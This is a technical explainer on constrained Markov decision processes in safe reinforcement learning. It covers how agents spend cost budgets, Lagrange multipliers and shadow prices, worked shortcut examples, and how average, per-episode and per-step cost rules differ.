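# Cumulative cost budgets in constrained Markov decision processes and how agents spend them

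## What a cumulative cost budget is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model in which an agent makes a series of decisions, earns reward for doing a task, and separately incurs a cost for behaviour that its designers want to limit. The agent may incur cost up to a set amount, called the cost budget. The standard treatment of the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which are typical goals in communication networks. The model was later applied to robots, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who study how agents can learn by trial and error without doing too much damage, now use it by default to state safety requirements.

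### A robot and its reward

The Point robot is a small simulated vehicle on a flat floor, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. In the Goal task, it has to reach a marked circle, and each time it arrives, the simulator moves the circle somewhere else. OpenAI released the robot and the task in 2019 as part of a test suite named Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in full in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

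The *state* is the robot's position and speed, and the positions of the goal and obstacles, at one moment. An *action* is a setting of the two controls, each a number between −1 and 1. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current work, the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training means adjusting that network. An *episode* is one run, which starts with a new random layout of the floor and stops after 1,000 steps.

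At every step the robot also receives a number called the *reward*. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation, this is how much closer the robot got to the goal during the step, times a constant, plus a bonus on arrival. Driving away from the goal gives a negative reward. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*. Many learning algorithms weight the sum with a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value.

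### Adding a cost

Hazards in Safety Gym are circles on the floor that the robot should stay out of. They have no physical substance, so the robot can drive across one without slowing down. The simulator records a cost c_t = 1 for each step the robot spends inside a hazard and c_t = 0 for every other step. A step that incurs cost is a violation. The cost does not affect the reward, so a robot that cuts across a hazard earns the same reward as it would have if the hazard were not there.

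That gives each policy two scores:

J_R(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}]

J_C(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{T−1}]

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, T is the number of steps in the episode, and E is the average over all the episodes that π might produce, given random layouts and the policy's own random choices. The CMDP problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

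The number d is the cost budget, and a policy that meets the condition is *feasible*. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Ray and colleagues used a single cost in their experiments, with a value of 1 for any unsafe contact, whatever its source. Some formulations also discount the cost, including the one in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), but the benchmark budgets discussed below apply to the undiscounted sum.

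The condition applies to a policy. It does not limit the cost an agent accumulates during training, when it may pass through thousands of worse policies. Ray and colleagues therefore separately track the average cost per step over the whole of training.

### Three meanings of "stay within 25"

The usual budget in this literature is 25, but "the agent must stay within 25" can mean at least three things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, treats these as separate mathematical problems, along with four more.

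| Reading | Condition | Name |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | c_t ≤ 25 for every t, with probability 1 | Per-step limit |
| In total, in every episode | c_0 + … + c_{T−1} ≤ 25, with probability 1 | Per-episode constraint |
| In total, on average over episodes | E[c_0 + … + c_{T−1}] ≤ 25 | Expected-cost constraint |

In a standard CMDP, the budget is the last of these, so "cost limit: 25" in a safe reinforcement learning paper should be read as an average over episodes unless the paper states otherwise.

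A per-step limit of 25 would have no effect on the Point robot, since no step can cost more than 1. The only per-step limit that would constrain it is zero, which would forbid it from ever entering a hazard. Per-step limits make more sense when the cost is a physical quantity. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of torque on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware.

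The difference between the per-episode and expected-cost readings is easier to overlook. A policy that keeps every episode within 25 also keeps the average within 25, but a policy whose average is within 25 can far exceed it in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Even a robot that parks inside a hazard for all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty, and incurs no cost in the other thirty-nine, has an average cost of exactly 25 and is feasible under the expected-cost reading.

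### The Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Most of the numbers researchers quote about cost budgets come from one family of simulated tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on a newer version of its physics simulator and added robots and tasks. Episodes normally run for up to 1,000 steps, and Ji and colleagues set the budget at 25 throughout, so an agent may spend on average 2.5% of a full episode in violation.

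In the navigation tasks, a robot travels among obstacles. PointGoal1, which appears often in the literature, is the Point robot on the Goal task at the first level of difficulty. It has eight hazards at random positions in a square three units wide, and one vase that the robot can hit without incurring cost. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a somewhat larger square, and hitting a vase does incur cost. Because so many hazards are placed at random in a small area, they often lie between the robot and its goal, and going around them leaves less time to reach the next one. Tetteh and Fleming suggest this overlap between dangerous and useful places as a possible explanation for why several of the stronger constraints they tried on PointGoal1 destroyed the robot's return without making its worst episodes safe.

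In the velocity tasks, simulated bodies such as a four-legged "ant" or a one-legged "hopper" earn reward for moving forward as fast as they can. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation defines the cost as 1 for each step on which the speed exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Each threshold is half the top speed reached by agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm that does not account for cost), which is 2.62 for the ant and 0.74 for the hopper. Because speed produces both reward and cost, the two conflict all the time in these tasks, whereas in navigation they conflict only where a hazard is in the way.

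A budget of 25 is stricter on some tasks than on others. Ji and colleagues report that an agent trained with plain PPO has an average cost of about 48 per episode on PointGoal1, so meeting the budget requires cutting violations by roughly half. On the ant's velocity task, the same kind of agent exceeds the threshold on 944 of 1,000 steps, so meeting the budget requires a 97% cut. These costs also don't measure how severe a violation is. A step at the edge of a hazard costs as much as a step at its center, and moving slightly above the speed threshold costs as much as moving at twice the threshold. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark suite, keeps hazard and velocity constraints but includes hazards whose cost grows with how far the agent enters them, and it lets the user tighten or loosen the budget.

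### Why a budget and not a penalty

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation and let an ordinary learning algorithm maximise the result. The penalised objective is J_R(π) − w·J_C(π), where the designer chooses the weight w.

The penalty weight w is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and fares turn out to be high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula gives the right weight for a desired level of safety before training begins. The agent will be unsafe if the weight is too small and may never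 learn the task if it is too large.

The right weight also depends on the units of the reward, which have nothing to do with safety. If every reward is multiplied by ten, w must also be multiplied by ten to keep the same best policy, but the budget d doesn't change, because it is measured in units of cost. In practice, plain PPO earns a return of about 26 on PointGoal1 and about 5,900 on the ant's velocity task. Tetteh and Fleming, whose method uses a fixed weight on each task, needed weights of roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation and 20 to 30 for the velocity tasks, more than a hundredfold difference, while the budget was 25 in both.

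When the designer sets a budget, most training methods still put a weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier, but they adjust it during training. The designer can therefore specify the outcome and leave the weight to the algorithm. This is most useful when the unit of cost means something to the people responsible for the system. For example, an engineer and a regulator can debate a target of one collision per hundred thousand trips. A limit of twenty-five steps inside a circle, by contrast, is a benchmark convention, and Safety Gym's designers deliberately left the threshold to whoever uses the suite.

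Critics object that the approach only moves the difficulty to defining the cost, and that an agent with a badly defined cost is unsafe however well it keeps to its budget. Ray and colleagues accept that the cost needs defining, but answer that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they do reward functions. They also expect a rule such as "do not strike a human" to carry over between jobs more easily than a reward for assembling widgets, but this is a conjecture that their experiments do not test. The objection still applies to any cost that leaves out some way of doing harm.

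Their paper gives another reason for a threshold. Safety requirements, they argue, usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A budget sets that point at d, with the drawback that a CMDP gives no credit for coming in under budget. Given two feasible policies with average costs of 2 and 25, it ranks the second higher if its return is greater by any margin.

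### Advantage, for reward and for cost

To see what an agent gets for the cost it incurs, one has to compare actions within a single state. The standard tool is the *advantage*, which Achiam and colleagues define for reward and cost alike. Let Q^π(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on. Let V^π(s) be the total it can expect if it follows π from the start. The advantage is the difference:

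A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Replacing reward with cost in the definition of the advantage function gives the cost advantage, A_C^π(s, a). A positive cost advantage means the action is more dangerous than the policy's average in that state, whereas a positive reward advantage means it is better than average.

Suppose the Point robot approaches a hazard with the goal on the far side, and its current policy is to drive across half the time and go around half the time. Crossing has an expected further reward of 10 and an expected further cost of 6, while going around has an expected reward of 9 and a cost of 0. The policy's averages in this state are then 9.5 for reward and 3 for cost. Crossing therefore has a reward advantage of +0.5 and a cost advantage of +3, and going around has a reward advantage of −0.5 and a cost advantage of −3.

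These local comparisons add up to the two totals in the CMDP problem. Achiam and colleagues use a known identity, which for discounted totals can be written

J(π′) − J(π) = E_{π′}[ Σ γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t) ]

where E_{π′} is the average over episodes in which the agent follows a new policy π′. In words, the change in total reward from π to π′ is the sum of the old policy's advantages, collected along the path that the new policy takes. The same holds for total cost with A_C^π in place of A^π. A robot that switches to crossing every time gains half a unit of reward at this hazard, relative to its old policy, and uses up three more units of its budget. Whether that is a good purchase depends on what three units of cost would buy at the other hazards on the floor.

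## Predicting where an optimal agent will spend its budget

In the last example, the robot gains a sixth of a unit of reward for each unit of budget it spends crossing the hazard. For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, we can tell exactly whether that trade is worthwhile by solving a linear program. The solution includes a single rate for trading cost against reward, which settles nearly every choice the agent faces.

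### A linear program over occupancy measures

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of the same numbers. With the policy's action probabilities as the unknowns, a CMDP does not have this form. The return is not a weighted sum of those probabilities, because a different action early in an episode changes which states the robot visits later.

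The way out is to choose other unknowns. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often, in expectation, the policy takes each action in each state. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define it for episodes of fixed length as

q_t(s, a) = the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a there

The expected reward at step t is the reward of each state and action, weighted by this probability. Adding up the steps gives

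J_R = Σ q_t(s, a) r(s, a)

J_C = Σ q_t(s, a) c(s, a)

where the sums run over all steps, states and actions. Both totals are now plain weighted sums of the unknowns.

Not every table of numbers q is the occupancy measure of some policy. The entries must be non-negative, and at the first step those for each state must add up to the probability that an episode starts there. After that, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability that flows into it from the step before:

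Σ_a q_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) q_t(s, a)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These conditions and the budget constraint, J_C ≤ d, are also linear, so the CMDP is now a linear program that standard software can solve. The solution gives a policy in which the agent in state s at step t takes action a with probability q_t(s, a) / Σ_b q_t(s, b). Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, set out the same program for discounted totals, where a visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t.

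Solving the program requires knowing P, and the table needs an entry for every state and action. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) write in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a main reason CMDPs had been slow to catch on in reinforcement learning was that it was unclear how to extend the linear program to unknown models or to large or continuous state spaces. Nobody can write the table for the Point robot, because its position and speed vary continuously. The program is still useful there because it shows what an optimal policy looks like.

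Chow and colleagues cite a theorem by Altman that, in problems where every episode ends, some optimal policy depends only on the current state (which must include the step number if episodes have a fixed length). An agent under an expected-cost constraint therefore gains nothing by tracking how much cost it has already incurred.

### The Lagrangian and the price of cost

To find out which costs are worth incurring, one moves the budget out of the constraints and into the objective. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

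L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The nonnegative Lagrange multiplier λ is measured in units of reward per unit of cost. The agent's objective falls by λ for every unit by which its average cost exceeds the budget d, and rises by λ for every unit left unspent. With λ fixed, the term λd is constant, so the best policy solves an ordinary decision problem with reward r − λc. This is the penalised objective of the previous section, with λ in place of the weight w.

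A feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. For every λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is therefore at least as large as the best return any feasible policy can earn. A standard theorem on linear programs, strong duality, adds that for some price λ* the two are equal. Writing π* for an optimal policy of the CMDP, we have

J_R(π*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ max over π of L(π, λ*) = J_R(π*)

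Both ends of this chain are the same number, so everything between them must be equal too. That has two consequences.

One is that π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, which makes it an optimal policy for the ordinary problem with reward r − λ*c. In an ordinary problem, an optimal agent takes an action with the highest expected total from that point on. With Q_R and Q_C for the expected further reward and cost of an action under π*, it chooses a costlier action a over a safer action b when

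Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, b) > λ* · (Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s, b))

An optimal agent accepts extra cost when the extra reward per unit of extra cost exceeds λ*, and declines it when the ratio is below λ*. This threshold is the same in every state because a single budget covers all states.

The other consequence is *complementary slackness*, the condition that λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0. Either λ* is zero or the agent uses exactly its whole budget. An optimal agent never leaves budget unused when incurring more cost would increase its reward.

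When a state offers more than two options, an option's extra reward and extra cost depend on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose the robot can go around a hazard for no reward and no cost, clip its edge for a reward of 6 and a cost of 1, or drive through the middle for a reward of 10 and a cost of 3. At a price of 2.5 per unit of cost, an optimal robot clips the edge. The middle route earns 3.3 per unit of cost overall, but compared with clipping the edge, it adds only 4 reward for 2 more units of cost, or 2 per unit, which is less than the price.

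Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, developed this approach for long-run averages of reward and cost per step. They proved that raising λ never increases the average reward or the average cost of the policy that maximizes reward minus λ times cost. One can therefore search for the right λ by raising it when the policy's cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under budget. They also proved that if a policy is optimal for some λ ≥ 0 and its cost equals the budget exactly, it solves the constrained problem, which gives a way to check an answer.

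### Five shortcuts and a budget of 8

Suppose that the robot passes five shortcuts in every episode and can take or skip each one. Skipping brings no reward and no cost, and taking one shortcut doesn't affect the others. The average cost per episode may be at most 8.

| Shortcut | Reward | Cost | Reward per unit of cost | Reward − 2 × cost | Optimal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5 | +6 | always |
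| B | 9 | 3 | 3 | +3 | always |
| C | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | half the time |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 | −4 | never |
| E | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | −9 | never |

The occupancy measure comes down to five numbers here, the probabilities p_A to p_E of taking each shortcut. The linear program is to maximise

10p_A + 9p_B + 12p_C + 4p_D + p_E

subject to

2p_A + 3p_B + 6p_C + 4p_D + 5p_E ≤ 8

with every probability between 0 and 1.

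Luedtke, Kaufmann and Chambaz (2016), in *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits*, analyse a program of the same form, for an agent that picks a set of options in each round under a limit on expected cost. The program is the fractional knapsack problem, which George Dantzig solved in 1957. The solution is to take the options in decreasing order of reward per unit of cost until the budget runs out, and to take the last one only part of the time. For the robot, A and B together cost 5, which leaves 3 of its budget. C costs 6, so the robot can take it in half the episodes, for a total return of 10 + 9 + 6 = 25.

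C has the largest reward of the five shortcuts and is the only one the robot uses half the time. A robot that ranked the shortcuts by reward would take C first, spend its remaining two units on A, and earn 22.

The second-to-last column of the table shows why no feasible policy can return more than 25. It lists each shortcut's net value at λ = 2, which is its gain in return minus twice its cost. This is 6 for A, 3 for B, zero for C, and negative for D and E. The Lagrangian is the sum of the net values of the shortcuts taken, plus the constant 2 × 8 = 16. It is therefore at most 6 + 3 + 16 = 25 for any policy, and a feasible policy's return cannot exceed its Lagrangian, so λ* = 2.

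The same column shows how far each mistake lowers the return below the optimum. Always skipping B loses 3, always taking D loses 4, and each unit of unspent budget loses 2. Any policy's total shortfall on this problem is the sum of these losses. The robot that takes C and A uses the whole budget and takes neither D nor E, but it skips B, so its return is 3 below the optimum. Luedtke and colleagues derive a general formula of this kind, with separate terms for good options missed, poor options taken and budget unspent.

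The robot's average cost of 8 consists of 2 at A, 3 at B and 3 at C, because the robot can incur at most 2 units of cost at A. An inspector therefore won't necessarily find most of the violations at A. The agent spends its budget on the shortcuts in order of reward per unit of cost, but the number of violations at each shortcut also depends on how much cost the agent incurs by using it.

If the robot tosses a coin in each episode to decide about C, about half its episodes cost 5 and the rest cost 11. The expected cost meets the budget of 8, but each episode that costs 11 exceeds it by 3. A rule that capped each episode separately would forbid this policy.

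The same logic applies in medicine. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital with too few intensive-care beds and two types of patient. Intensive care raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points for type A and by 5 for type B, but type A needs a bed for 20 days and type B for 5. For every 100 beds, treating type B saves one patient per day, while treating type A, who benefit more individually, saves one every two days.

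Kalashnov and colleagues also deal with costs that are uncertain when the agent chooses. They show that the right score is the expected benefit divided by the expected cost, not the average of the individual ratios. For example, a shortcut might have a reward of 6 and cost 1 in half the episodes and 11 in the other half. The individual ratios are 6 and about 0.55, which average about 3.3, so the shortcut appears better than C. But its expected cost is 6, so its true ratio is 1, and the robot should skip it at a price of 2.

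Later consequences can change the ranking of the shortcuts. Suppose A leads into a narrow corridor where the robot cannot avoid four further steps of cost. Taking A then yields 10 units of reward for 6 of cost, a ratio of 1.7, and the optimal robot no longer takes it. It always takes B and takes C in five episodes out of six, while the price stays at 2. A violation can also be worthwhile even when its immediate reward and cost make it look wasteful. If, in the original example, D opened a route to 6 more units of reward at no further cost, its ratio would rise from 1 to 2.5. The robot would then spend its last three units on D and never take C.

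### Why one budget needs only one coin toss

An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random. Under a budget, an optimal policy may have to choose at random, as C shows, but only to a limited extent. This limit follows from a counting argument.

If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow. At a corner, the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. The program for a CMDP has one flow equation for each state the agent can be in at each step, plus one budget constraint. Every state the agent reaches must have at least one action with a positive variable, which accounts for one positive variable per flow equation. The budget constraint allows one more. So at most one state, at one step, has two actions with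 positive probability, and the agent behaves deterministically everywhere else.

Beutler and Ross first proved that a mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal, and reported in a note added in proof that one can always find an optimal policy that randomises between two actions in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* extends this to K limits on long-run average cost, where randomising in at most K states is enough. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives the equivalent result for discounted totals. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) covers undiscounted totals, which the benchmark budgets use. (The "cemetery" is the state in which an episode ends.) It proves that, under mild conditions, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic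 policies is optimal with J constraints, so one budget needs at most two policies. In the example with five shortcuts, one policy takes A and B, the other takes A, B and C, and each is chosen with equal probability.

The agent can mix two policies in more than one way. If it tosses its coin once, at the start of an episode, the average cost is the weighted average of the two policies' costs, so the right probability is (8 − 5) / (11 − 5) = ½. Beutler and Ross have the agent toss at every step. They warn that the long-run frequencies are then not the weighted average of those under the two policies, because each toss affects where the agent is at the next one. The agent can also mix without randomness. For a single constraint on long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a round-robin policy, which alternates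 on a fixed schedule, is also optimal. The robot could take C in every second episode.

The results for long-run averages require the process to settle into a single recurring set of states under every deterministic policy. A small problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) does not meet this condition. An agent moves between a base and two regions, must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise be at the base as much as possible. In the paper's solution, the agent chooses between its two available actions with equal probability in all three places. Although there are only two constraints, no policy that depends only on the current place can do as well by randomising in fewer than three places. The condition fails because a deterministic agent could stay in either region for ever, which cannot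 happen in tasks with episodes that end.

The coin toss also explains a disagreement about what it takes to solve a CMDP. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes training with the multiplier fixed at λ* as equivalent to solving the constrained problem, an idea Moskovitz and colleagues call "the scalarization fallacy". The five-shortcut example supports Moskovitz and colleagues. When the multiplier is exactly 2, C breaks even, so "A and B", "A, B and C" and every mixture of the two maximise the Lagrangian. A learning algorithm with the multiplier fixed at 2 could return any of them, with an average cost anywhere from 5 to 11. A slightly higher multiplier gives an average cost of 5, and a slightly lower one gives 11. The multiplier shows which shortcuts are worth taking, but the budget is still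 needed to decide how often to take C.

The problem disappears when the robot takes each shortcut either in every episode or in none. With a budget of 11 instead of 8, it can take A, B and C in every episode, and any penalty between 1 and 2 produces exactly that policy.

### The return-cost frontier

The *return-cost frontier* plots the best return achievable in the CMDP against the budget. For the five shortcuts, it consists of straight segments, one per shortcut, ordered by ratio.

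| Budget | Shortcut that the last unit buys | λ* | Return at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A | 5 | 10 |
| 2 to 5 | B | 3 | 19 |
| 5 to 11 | C | 2 | 31 |
| 11 to 15 | D | 1 | 35 |
| 15 to 20 | E | 0.2 | 36 |
| above 20 | none | 0 | 36 |

Raising the budget from 8 to 9 lets the robot take C in two-thirds of its episodes instead of half. The return rises from 25 to 27, an increase of 2, which is λ*. This holds generally. No policy's Lagrangian at λ* exceeds the best return under the budget d, so for every policy

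J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π*) + λ*(J_C(π) − d)

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the frontier at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Where the frontier is smooth or straight, λ* must equal its slope. At a corner, such as the one at d = 11, λ* can take any value from 1 to 2, because adding a unit of budget raises the return by 1 and removing a unit lowers it by 2.

Economists call this quantity the *shadow price*. *DARTS* (2026), a method for running sequential experiments on a budget, defines it as the extra reward that one more unit of budget would yield, which is zero when the budget is slack.

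The frontier never gets steeper as the budget grows, so the first units of budget are the most valuable. This is because the agent can choose randomly between any two policies at the start of each episode. By varying the probabilities, it can achieve any combination of expected return and cost on the straight line between them, so the frontier can't fall below that line. λ* is therefore a reliable guide only to small changes in budget. For example, λ* is 2 at a budget of 8, so a designer might expect raising the budget to 15 to add 14 to the return, but it adds 10.

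A designer can also use this trade-off to check the budget. Setting the budget at 8 means giving up 2 units of reward to prevent each further unit of cost. If that seems too much or too little for the harm a unit of cost represents, the budget is wrong.

Spoor and colleagues estimated frontiers for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks by training agents at each of 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. The slopes differed between tasks and within them. Separate runs, in which a standard rule adjusted the multiplier during training, indicate how large the differences are. On PointGoal1, agents had an average return of 6.6 with a budget of 10 and 22.8 with a budget of 25, or about one more unit of return per extra unit of cost. Beyond 25, judging by plain PPO's return of 26 at a cost of 48, each extra unit of cost adds only about a seventh of a unit of return. On PointCircle1, another navigation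 task, the return barely changed, from 42.4 with a budget of 10 to 41.8 with 25. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at several budgets.

### When the prediction fails

The rule that an agent spends where reward per unit of cost is highest may not hold if the budget doesn't restrict the agent, if the agent can't avoid the cost, if it can't tell the relevant states apart, or if training hasn't found the optimum.

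With a *slack budget*, an agent can maximize its reward without using the whole budget, so saving cost gains it nothing. If the robot with the five shortcuts had a budget of 25, it would take them all, for a return of 36 at a cost of 20, including the one at E that adds five units of cost for one unit of reward. Reward per unit of cost no longer predicts which shortcuts the robot takes, because it takes every one with a positive reward. It would also have no reason to avoid a hazard that brings no reward, as long as the total cost stayed within 25. An observer who finds such pointless violations in a trained agent should first check whether the budget is slack.

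*Unavoidable cost* uses up budget without earning reward. Suppose every episode starts with the robot inside a hazard, and it needs four steps to get out. It can then choose how to spend only 4 of its 8 units. The optimal robot always takes A and takes B two-thirds of the time, the return falls to 16, and λ* rises to 3. Half of all violations now occur at the start. The rule still predicts the other half correctly because it compares extra reward with extra cost, and steps the robot has to take anyway add no extra cost. If escaping took more than eight steps, no policy would be feasible.

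Beutler and Ross point out that the Lagrangian can fail altogether when the budget exactly equals the lowest achievable cost, because no finite Lagrange multiplier is large enough to hold the agent to that minimum. This can happen when actions vary continuously. For example, if the reward for entering a hazard grew with the square root of the cost, the ratio of reward to cost would grow without limit as the cost approached zero, so some small intrusion would be worthwhile under any finite multiplier.

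An agent that *cannot tell states apart* has to treat them alike. Suppose the robot's sensors register B and D as the same place, so that it must take both equally often. Together they bring 13 units of reward for 7 of cost, a ratio of just under 1.9, which is worse than C's. The robot's best policy is now to take A and C in every episode, for a return of 22. It never uses B, even though B is the second-best shortcut. To an observer who can distinguish B from D, the robot appears to rank its options by reward alone, but its policy is optimal given what it can sense. Neural-network policies can have a milder form of this problem even with good sensors, because changing the network to reduce cost in one state usually alters behaviour in similar states too.

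*Incomplete training* is the hardest of these to rule out, because the rule describes an optimum and a trained agent may be far from it. In Spoor and colleagues' runs on PointCircle1 with a budget of 25, agents with a fixed multiplier chosen for that budget had an average cost of only 4.8, leaving four-fifths of the budget unspent. They lost little return because the frontier is so flat: agents with an automatically adjusted multiplier spent 23.4 and earned a return of 46.1 instead of 45.2. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 10, agents trained with the same automatic method overspent, with an average cost of 27.5. Such an agent gives cost too little weight relative to reward. Its violations will include many that an optimal agent with a budget of 10 would refuse, and ranking the hazards by reward per unit of cost will not identify them unless one also knows how much reward the agent actually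 requires per unit of cost.

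## Choosing between a total budget and a per-step limit

With an average budget of 8, the robot takes shortcuts A and B in every episode and C in half of them, for a return of 25. The designer could instead apply the limit of 8 to each episode separately, or limit the cost of each step. Either change alters which shortcuts the robot takes, because each rule allows a reward-seeking agent to incur cost in different ways.

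### The five shortcuts under other rules

Suppose that each shortcut incurs its whole cost in a single step. The robot's best policy under each rule is then:

| Rule | Shortcuts taken | Return | Average cost | Costliest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 per episode | A, B, and C half the time | 25 | 8 | 11 |
| At most 8 in every episode | A, C | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| At most 3 per step | A, B | 19 | 5 | 5 |
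| At most 4 per step | A, B, D | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| At most 6 per step | all five | 36 | 20 | 20 |

Under the per-episode constraint, the robot can no longer offset an episode that costs 11 with one that costs 5. Its best choice within the budget of 8 is to take shortcuts A and C in every episode. It chooses C over B, even though C earns a reward of 2 per unit of cost and B earns 3, because A and B together leave only 3 units, which is too few to add C. The ranking by reward per unit of cost therefore no longer predicts the robot's choices, and the return from each extra unit of budget no longer falls steadily as the budget grows. Raising the per-episode budget from 5 to 7 adds nothing to the return, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds 8, because A, B and C then fit together.

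Uncertainty about costs also matters more under this rule. The earlier shortcut, which costs either 1 or 11, fits an average budget of 8 because its expected cost is 6. If no episode may cost more than 8, the robot can never take the shortcut, whatever the reward.

A per-step limit of 3 leaves the robot with A and B. Raising the limit to 4 adds D, which brings the total to 9, more than 8, even though every step is within the limit. With an average budget of 9, the robot would earn 27 instead of 23 because it would choose C over D. A per-step limit allows or excludes an action based on its cost alone, so the agent has no reason to be selective among the allowed actions. With a limit of 6, the robot even takes E, which costs 5 for a reward of 1.

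What a per-step limit allows also depends on how a cost is spread over time. If the robot took six steps to cross C, at a cost of 1 each, a per-step limit of 1 would allow C but exclude A, even though A does only a third as much harm.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, calculated how much stricter cost rules reduce the return on a ten-step problem where an unconstrained agent earns a reward of 25 at a cost of 25. With a threshold of 15 on the average cost, the best return was 15.00. When they applied the same threshold to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the costliest fraction of episodes, the return fell to 12.07 for the worst half and 9.40 for the worst tenth. Those figures are for policies that depend only on the current state. Policies that also respond to the cost so far, which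 the next section covers, earned 14.40 and 13.93, so most of the loss came from not taking past costs into account.

### The gaps each rule leaves

| Rule | What the agent may still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of 25 | Offset bad episodes with good ones | 1,000 violations in one episode out of forty |
| | Concentrate its cost in one stretch | 25 violations in a row |
| | Trade frequent mild harm for rare severe harm | One event of cost 250 every ten episodes |
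| At most 25 in every episode | Concentrate its cost in one stretch | 25 violations in a row, in every episode |
| At most 1 per step | Accumulate small costs without limit | 0.9 on each of 1,000 steps, a total of 900 |
| | Stay just under the limit | Driving at 99.9% of the speed limit throughout |

An average budget restricts single episodes only loosely. Since cost is never negative, a policy with an average cost of 25 can reach 250 in at most one episode in ten, and 1,000 in at most one in forty. The robot that spends one whole episode in forty inside a hazard is therefore the extreme case. In language models, the same averaging can let very safe answers to some prompts offset unsafe answers to others.

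The timing of violations within an episode can matter as much as their number. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that a prolonged violation does more harm than a few brief ones. They measured the longest unbroken run of violations as a share of the episode's length, focusing on the worst tenth of the data from each phase of training. On one navigation task, two training methods both violated on 11% of steps over all of training, but in the last third, the longest runs covered about 20% of an episode for one method and 50% for the other. This measure can miss overspending. Agents trained with a third method had the shortest runs of all because they took the most direct route, straight through the forbidden region, at a cost of 9 against a budget of 5.

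A per-episode constraint limits the total cost but not when the agent incurs it. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov*, describe a similar problem with fairness in mobile-phone base stations that have an energy budget no run may exceed. They point out that under the usual measure of fairness, a policy that serves a user only during the first 60% of the period can score as well as one that spreads the same service evenly. They therefore divide the period into windows and score each separately. A designer could split a cost budget the same way, for example into 2.5 for every hundred steps instead of 25 for every thousand.

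Operating just under a per-step limit is harmless if the limit already includes a safety margin. Without one, a small error in sensing or control can cause a violation, and an agent that maximises reward will leave no room for error unless it is penalised for violations.

### Episodes that end early

An agent has fewer chances to incur cost in a shorter episode. In Safety-Gymnasium's hopper task, an episode can end early, for instance when the robot falls. A hopper that exceeds the speed threshold on 25 steps and then falls has the same total cost as one that exceeds it on 25 of 1,000 steps.

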